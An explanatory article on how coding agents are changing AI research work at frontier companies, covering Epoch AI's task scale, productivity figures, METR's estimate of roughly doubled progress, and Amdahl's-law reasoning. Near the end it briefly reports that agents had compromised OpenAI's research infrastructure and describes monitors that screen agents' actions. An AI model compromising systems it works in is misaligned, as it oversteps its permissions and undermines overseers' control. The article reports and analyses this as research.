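# What human AI researchers still contribute when AI writes the code

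## What does an AI researcher do besides writing code?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research in the term, as well as research that makes models more capable. It divides the work into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Every stage involves programming, and until recently a researcher had to write and debug most of the code by hand to try an idea.

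Coding agents have taken over much of the work of writing code. These are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's codebase.

### How one idea gets into a model

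A large language model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the program, adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further on selected examples and graded tasks, test it and release it. The main pre-training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can use a huge number of chips for weeks or months. No company wants to risk a run like that on an untried idea, so researchers test ideas in cheaper trials first.

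Developers use programs called filters to remove spam, duplicate pages and filler from the web text they train models on. Suppose a researcher reads a few hundred discarded pages and notices that the current filter throws out scruffy forum threads in which people work through maths problems step by step. A filter that kept those threads might produce a model that is better at maths. This is still a hunch, and colleagues have hunches of their own that need time and chips, so somebody has to decide whether it deserves a week of work.

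Next the researcher turns the hunch into a test. The obvious one is to train two small models that differ only in their data, one on the old filter's text and one on the new filter's. Both have to train on the same amount of text, because if the new filter keeps more, the second model might do better merely because it trained on more. The forum threads might also contain questions from the maths test, in which case a higher score would reflect memory. And the model might improve at maths but get worse at something else, which the researcher will only see by testing for it.

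Agents can do nearly all of the coding that comes next. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues (2026) describe building a small open model of the same name, with about 7 billion parameters. They gave an agent a set of quality requirements for the training text. The agent wrote and ran filtering scripts, inspected the resulting text's make-up, and revised its rules until the text met the requirements. Other agents launched training jobs, read the logs when a job failed and changed the settings. To compare models trained on different mixtures of data, the team used 2,503 short tests, which together take two or three minutes to run. AI systems helped write the tests, while researchers defined what each one should measure and approved it. The comparisons showed that heavy training on reasoning examples could make the model wordier and slightly worse at following strict instructions,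 which is the kind of tradeoff to watch for in the forum-thread experiment.

The first trial is small to save computation. Pre-training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a trial with a hundredth of the main model's parameters and a hundredth of its text needs about one ten-thousandth of the computation. But results at that size may not carry over to the main model. For example, the small model might gain from the forum threads only because it is bad at arithmetic that a large model would pick up anyway. So the researcher repeats the comparison with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text, which takes a hundred times as much computation as the first trial. Both trials draw on the company's experiment compute, which is the chips and running time available for trying out ideas, so each larger trial uses compute that could have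 run a hundred small ones.

Suppose a change to the training recipe raises the maths score by two points in a small trial and by one point in a larger one. The gain could be real, it could disappear in the full-size model, or it could be chance, since scores vary between runs of the same recipe. The researcher can pay for another run, drop the idea, or argue for putting it into the main model. Other teams will be arguing for their own changes, and two changes that each help separately may interfere with each other, so someone has to decide which ones to include.

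In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

### Sixty tasks and a scale

Writing the filter was one part of a longer job. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho tried to list the whole job in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They complained that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure. The AI 2027 scenario, for instance, relied on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. But the tasks used to measure time horizons leave out much research work, such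 as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

Their model was O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, and which economists use to study automation. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything that anyone at an AI company does. From a literature review and their own brainstorming, the three drew up more than sixty narrower tasks and sorted them into six phases:

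- *Decide*: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and chips. In the filter example, this includes giving the hunch its week and, at the end, letting the new filter into the main run.
- *Design*: research ideas and engineering specifications, including the plan for two models that differ only in their data.
- *Build*: code and datasets, so the filter itself and the text it lets through.
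- *Run*: training and evaluation runs, the hardware under them, and the serving of finished models to users.
- *Analyze*: what experiments, models, deployments and outside work show. Here the researcher asks whether one point on a maths test means anything.
- *Communicate*: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The phases divide further into tasks. *Run*, for example, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining large clusters of chips, and keeping public services stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It divided tasks that call for judgement more finely, because people disagree most about those. The list therefore has separate entries for choosing the next experiment, committing a large amount of compute to a project, and deciding what goes into the main model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list leaves out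 safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The last column below shows the ratings for the invented data filter.

| Rating | Epoch AI's definition | The data filter at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| 1, marginal | AI helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing, but the same people do the work in the same way | The researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a function |
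| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The researcher accepts suggested lines and checks each one |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The researcher asks for a spam rule, then a duplicates rule, and fits them together |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves | The researcher asks for a filter that keeps worked maths solutions and looks over a sample of the output |
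| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The filter goes into use and nobody has looked at it |

The ratings are the judgement of Denain, Kwon and Ho, who call their method "quite subjective" and asked readers for corrections. The list appeared in a newsletter that, Epoch AI notes there, gives its writers' views and not necessarily the group's. The three writers also concede that a list of what people do now could mislead, because AI systems might not need to write each other memos and might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research.

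Companies still took up the scale within months. Anthropic applied it to its own work in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, which is level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under several hundred headings. Claude then looked into how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude models were therefore rating Claude's own contribution. The rise since February is probably more reliable than either figure, since a lenient rater would have inflated both.

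A company-wide share also hides which tasks are the stubborn ones. For that, the ratings by Jiyan He and colleagues are more useful, though they come from a much smaller project and use a different scale. Nine people who had built the model each rated 11 kinds of work from 1 to 5. At level 2 on their scale, AI carries out procedures that people have specified. At level 4 it plans, acts and corrects itself within goals that people have set, and only at level 5 does it also choose the research goals. (Epoch's level 5 does not require that.)

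The team settled on level 4 for running and monitoring experiments and for the engineering that puts a finished model into service. It settled on level 2 for designing the model's architecture, meaning its internal structure, and for designing the learning algorithm that trains it. Nobody rated either of those above 3. The other seven kinds of work, including data engineering, came out at level 3, and only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. Nine colleagues rating their own workflow is weak evidence, and small differences on such a scale mean nothing. But the two-level gap between running experiments and designing the architectures and algorithms to test seems too wide to be explained by the raters' mood.

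### Engineering, research and taste

The tasks rated highest are mostly engineering, and those rated lowest are mostly research. Engineering means making something work when it is fairly clear what working would look like. The filter, for example, has to get through billions of pages without crashing, and a crash is obvious. Research means finding out something nobody knows yet, in this case whether the forum threads help, and a mistaken answer can look exactly like a correct one. Most jobs in the field mix the two, so the distinction is more between tasks in a researcher's week than between people.

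Researchers often use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Experimental taste is the part of it that applies once the problem is chosen, which is designing experiments and interpreting them. Suspecting that the maths test has leaked into the training text is an example of experimental taste. Noticing the forum threads and deciding to spend a week on them instead of on something else takes research taste in the wide sense, because it involves choosing what to study.

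A researcher's taste in choosing experiments has economic value. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong forum article about measuring this skill in AI models, treats it as a multiplier on compute, because whoever picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 trials. A researcher whose trials teach something useful one time in five gets 20 useful results, while a colleague whose trials do so one time in twenty gets five. Once the chips are fully booked, faster coding doesn't close that gap.

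### What researchers expected in 2024

The idea that AI would take over engineering before other research work is older than the current agents. For *Automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI report, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. Four of them had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source models. The interviewees described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, with smaller loops inside it when a bug or an unexpected number during an experiment starts another round of guessing and testing.

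Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are very important to a project, yet these seemed to take up little dedicated time. Most of their time went to engineering and debugging. One interviewee explained that a poor choice of topic at the start hurts the whole project. A decision made in an afternoon can determine whether two months of coding were worth doing, which is a reason to be cautious about any figure for the share of work that AI does.

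All eight interviewees expected AI to take on implementation, such as coding and debugging, over the following five years, but not to form hypotheses or analyze results. They thought debugging would be easy to automate because it is easy to check whether a bug is gone, and monitoring training runs would be easy because it is repetitive. They thought coming up with ideas and analyzing results would be hard to automate because both require long chains of reasoning in situations that no training data covers. They were less sure about organizing very large training runs, where much of the know-how is never written down.

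The interviewees disagreed about how quickly AI would automate research. Two expected only modest help with routine code. Four expected steadily better assistants but little full automation. The two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments described in ordinary language, and even they seem to have been too cautious. In September 2026, two years after the interviews, OpenAI announced that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

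The sample was only eight people, some of them recruited through professional connections, but the order they predicted has held up better than their timing. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When the company sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch's six phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This measures what researchers ask agents to do, which may differ from what agents could do.

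Two interviewees raised a different worry, that handing over the coding could harm the rest of a researcher's work. One told Owen that in work nobody has done before, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing the research well, because the researcher has to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. In the filter example, a researcher who wrote the rules would know that one of them lets through pages with numbered answers, and might immediately suspect leaked test questions. A researcher who had an agent write the filter would learn about that rule only if they thought to check.

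## What do people at AI companies do now that agents write the code?

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct Claude and review the code it writes. One employee there said in the spring of 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from two company documents, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's report on research acceleration (September 2026). Both companies sell coding agents and chose which figures to publish. No other AI company has described its researchers' daily work in as much detail, but several of the figures measure something narrower than they first appear to.

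### Agent hours and agent bills

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human labour. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as a workday, so the ratio is about 25 agent hours per person per day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

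The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day the researchers work. But OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends six hours hunting for a bug in the wrong file adds six hours to the total, while a better model that fixes the same bug in ten minutes adds ten minutes. The ratio could even fall in a year when agents became much more useful.

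Spending figures have the same weakness. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. These figures use the prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be quite different.

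Kahn thinks the gap between the median and the heaviest users exists because a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are still hesitant. That may be right, but some of the gap probably comes from differences between jobs, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

A growing number of researchers also run four or more agents at the same time. OpenAI measures each person's peak for the day and includes subagents, which are helpers that other agents start. Someone who makes one request to an agent that briefly starts three helpers therefore counts as running four. The trend is good evidence that more work happens in parallel, but much weaker evidence that people are supervising four projects at once.

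### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs.

High-level planning had a minimal share partly because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and code takes far more of them than a decision does. A researcher might spend a few hundred tokens asking an agent whether the forum-thread filter is worth a week of work, and the agent might then spend a hundred thousand writing it. Planning would be a tiny share of the total, even if the agent's advice had decided the question.

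Google has published much less about its researchers' work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much depends on the task. This could cover anything from a quick brainstorm to a finished design.

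The growth in technical help has a counterpart in what OpenAI's researchers no longer ask each other. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where they seek technical support from other teams, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. (Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI mentions only one.)

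This evidence comes from one channel and a few teams, but it is more convincing than the agent hours, because researchers whose experiments stayed broken would presumably have kept asking for help. An employee at Anthropic regretted the same change. Colleagues used to get to know each other through small favours, such as getting a script to run. The employee wrote that Claude is faster, "but each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration."

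OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over the period, which would have led researchers to run more experiments anyway. The count also doesn't distinguish good experiments from bad ones. When a trial takes ten minutes of a researcher's attention instead of three days, researchers have reason to try weaker ideas, so the number of experiments can grow much faster than the number of useful results.

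### Lines of code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

Google's share is similar. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure covers all of the company's new code, so it does not show how much AI research code the agents write.

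The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer on their own.

Comparing these two figures suggests that 80% is too low. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who have mostly stopped typing code are unlikely to have written that much themselves. Anthropic's explanation is that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code other software generated automatically. The true share is probably closer to the leaders' estimate, so it has little room to rise, however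 much the agents improve.

Pichai seems to have reached a similar conclusion at Google. In October he said that the percentage of AI-written code was no longer relevant there and that the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

A more basic problem with the eightfold increase as a measure of productivity is that it counts lines of code. An agent that takes 400 lines to solve a problem a careful engineer would solve in 40 adds more code but makes the codebase harder to maintain. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

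Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Customers presumably benefited, but Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

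### How often the agents succeed

A more direct measure is whether the agents finish the work people give them. Anthropic groups Claude Code sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded on the open-ended problems 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier.

One of these problems was a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

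The success rates of OpenAI's agents also generally rose from January to July, across tasks of different lengths. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone corrected the agent, redirected it or took over at least once.

OpenAI's "over half" and Anthropic's 76% can't be compared directly because the two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI also counts tasks in which someone stepped in along the way. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 long tasks, 80 end well, and a person has to correct the agent in 45 of those. The success rate is 80% by OpenAI's definition and 35% by Anthropic's.

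Anthropic also uses another Claude model to judge the results, and OpenAI uses an agent to classify the outcomes. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may exclude much real research, since it can take weeks to learn whether an analysis was right. The success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers learn to avoid requests that agents get wrong, the rate rises without any improvement in the agents. If they give better agents harder problems, the rate understates the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that shifts in workload can move its figures in the short term.

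A fixed test avoids that problem. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

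This is strong evidence that Claude beats experts at this kind of task. The size of the speedup is much less meaningful, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for a company's largest training runs, so there is no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup there. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. The test also leaves out the parts of research before and after optimization. People chose the goal, the measure of success and the checks beforehand, and the fastest program wins.

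In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude work like the 800 fixes.

Few people can reliably estimate how much they would have done in a month without tools they use every hour. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than respondents reported. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and other research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

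Outsiders were more doubtful. In April 2026, the AI safety group Redwood Research published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The post roughly estimates that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner. A later outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported.

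### What people still do

Anthropic describes its employees' careers as a progression. Newcomers get a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the work at the first two stages. For example, the engineer whose training jobs were crashing gave Claude a goal and some access, and Claude worked out how to proceed.

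Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. It says people are better, for now, at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. One employee described the human advantage as "seeing the bigger picture." In Anthropic's own test, though, when a researcher had gone off course, Claude often suggested a better next step. Staff working with Claude have also now produced far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to turn most of them down.

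Anthropic's newer figures do not change this division of labour much. Claude led 26% of AI R&D in August, but Anthropic defines leading by Epoch AI's level 4, at which a person is still in charge. An AI system can lead the writing of a data filter without any say in whether the company needs one. The 26% would be startling if "AI leads" meant what *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes, a stage at which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

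People also step in when an agent's work goes wrong. OpenAI's figure for interventions shows how common this is on longer tasks, but not whether a typical intervention is a one-line hint or an afternoon's work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

These rescues may be getting harder to make. One Anthropic employee wrote that on good days everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter, but on other days everything breaks and they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, and it included this one even though it is unflattering to its product.

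People also check the agents' work. Google's engineers approve the code that AI generates. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, but people review code too, and they have become a bottleneck because there is so much more code. People see only a tiny part of what the agents do besides writing code. One automated system at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system reviews their actions afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

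People also decide when to pause or restrict work. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise on graded tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7 it restricted work on one of them, GPT-6 Astra, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Its researchers used about 85% of the freed computing for work on other models.

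## Why has research sped up less than coding?

Engineers at Anthropic merge about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, but the best outside estimate is that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as they used to. Some of the gap comes from counting lines of code, which overstates what the agents add. Most of it is probably because research also requires chips and a lot of decision-making, which faster coding doesn't provide.

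### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until then, most details about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies themselves.

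METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These scores matter because a company's staff can use a model for months before the public can, and some models are never released. METR could place such a model on the timeline by the date most employees got access to it. METR did not try the models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it never asked to.

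Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, like making a program pass its tests. METR is unsure how far its finding applies to other kinds of tasks, such as deciding whether the forum-thread filter deserves a week of work.

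The public evidence is a trend in scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. After October 2025, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions about how hard the test questions are relative to one another. Changing those assumptions gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

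The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make benchmarks a poor way to compare models from different developers. Only the first would be evidence against the doubling, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

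Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so some of the speedup may be a return to normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The newest internal models make it less likely that the speedup was a single lucky jump.

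### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The guess is very uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. The staff had no agreed view. Another researcher credited AI more directly, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

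So far, AI helps people with their research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very unsure how to put it together. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

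The evidence for the doubling is therefore the judgement of METR, an outside group that saw a great deal, and a rough public trend. This is much better than a company's own claim, but a reader who distrusts METR has only the trend, which is also compatible with quite a small acceleration.

### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed

Anthropic has made its own estimates for most of the year, and METR has criticized some of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation.

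In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress and that the gain was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." By August, the public version of its next risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

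METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

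In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

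### The trial that developers stopped wanting to join

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025, which is better evidence than a trend. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This was a good trial of tools from early 2025, when Claude wrote only a small share of Anthropic's code. It is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, though people still cite it to argue that coding agents don't help. The trial also found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them, and that finding still holds.

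METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but had trouble recruiting developers and timing their work. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers also had several agents working at once, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken.

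Others took part but withheld some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. If a developer withholds a task on which AI would save a day and submits one on which it would save ten minutes, the trial records only the ten minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggests. METR thinks newer models make developers materially faster, but no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure by how much.

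In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median developer reported working about three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, and the survey answers fit that. AI helps most with tasks that people would not have bothered to do by hand, and those tasks tend to be worth less.

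Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR considers this very loose evidence. But even if the estimate is accurate, the models could be improving only twice as fast.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The same goes for a research project. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by

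1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes up 40% of a ten-day project, the other six days go to planning, waiting for runs and reading the results. If agents make coding ten times faster, the four days of coding shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 6.4 days, which makes it 1.56 times faster. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six days, so it can be at most 1.67 times faster.

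The second tenfold improvement in coding therefore saves much less time than the first. Once the project takes 6.4 days, eliminating the remaining coding saves 0.4 days, while cutting the other work by a tenth saves 0.6. A researcher who avoids one pointless run now saves more time than the next generation of coding agents would.

The result depends heavily on how much of the project's time goes to coding. If coding took 80% of the time instead of 40%, the same tenfold speedup in coding would make the project 3.6 times faster. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 spent most of their time on engineering and debugging, so 40% may be low for some jobs.

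Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster, so it can underestimate the speedup when they change what they do. A researcher who once spent a day deciding which of five filter rules to test can now have agents build all five, replacing some of the thinking with extra code.

### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies about its researchers. Unless most of the extra code is waste, the increase rules out a strict bottleneck, in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. Under a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only let them double the time they spend on everything else, so they could use only twice as much code.

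Kwa's main estimate uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. In this formula, a researcher's output is the amount of code raised to one power, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to another, and the two powers add up to one. If the researcher spends half their time on coding, both powers are 0.5. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output.

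The gain depends little on how easily code and other work can replace each other. If they are hard to swap, coding must have become about 23 times faster per hour while researchers moved most of their time to other work, and the gain is 2.75. If they are very easy to swap, coding has become only about four times faster, but researchers now spend nearly all day on it, and the gain is 3.07.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code a training run depends on, where quality matters more. Kwa estimates that this brings the gain down to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer. In the 2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers the gain to about two.

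Other code, such as a web page for watching one's agents, works but hardly anyone needed it. Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

Research speeds up less than each researcher's output because it also depends on compute. Kwa used a rule of thumb that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Eight times the code becomes 2.8 times the work per researcher, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55) if compute stays the same. Kwa wrote this in July, four months before METR published its estimate of about two.

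Cotra does the same calculation in reverse and estimates a much larger effect on researchers. AI models improve because companies use more training compute and use it more efficiently. Suppose each contributes half of the usual progress. If training compute grows at the same rate as before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, with the bottom of the range lowered to 2 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

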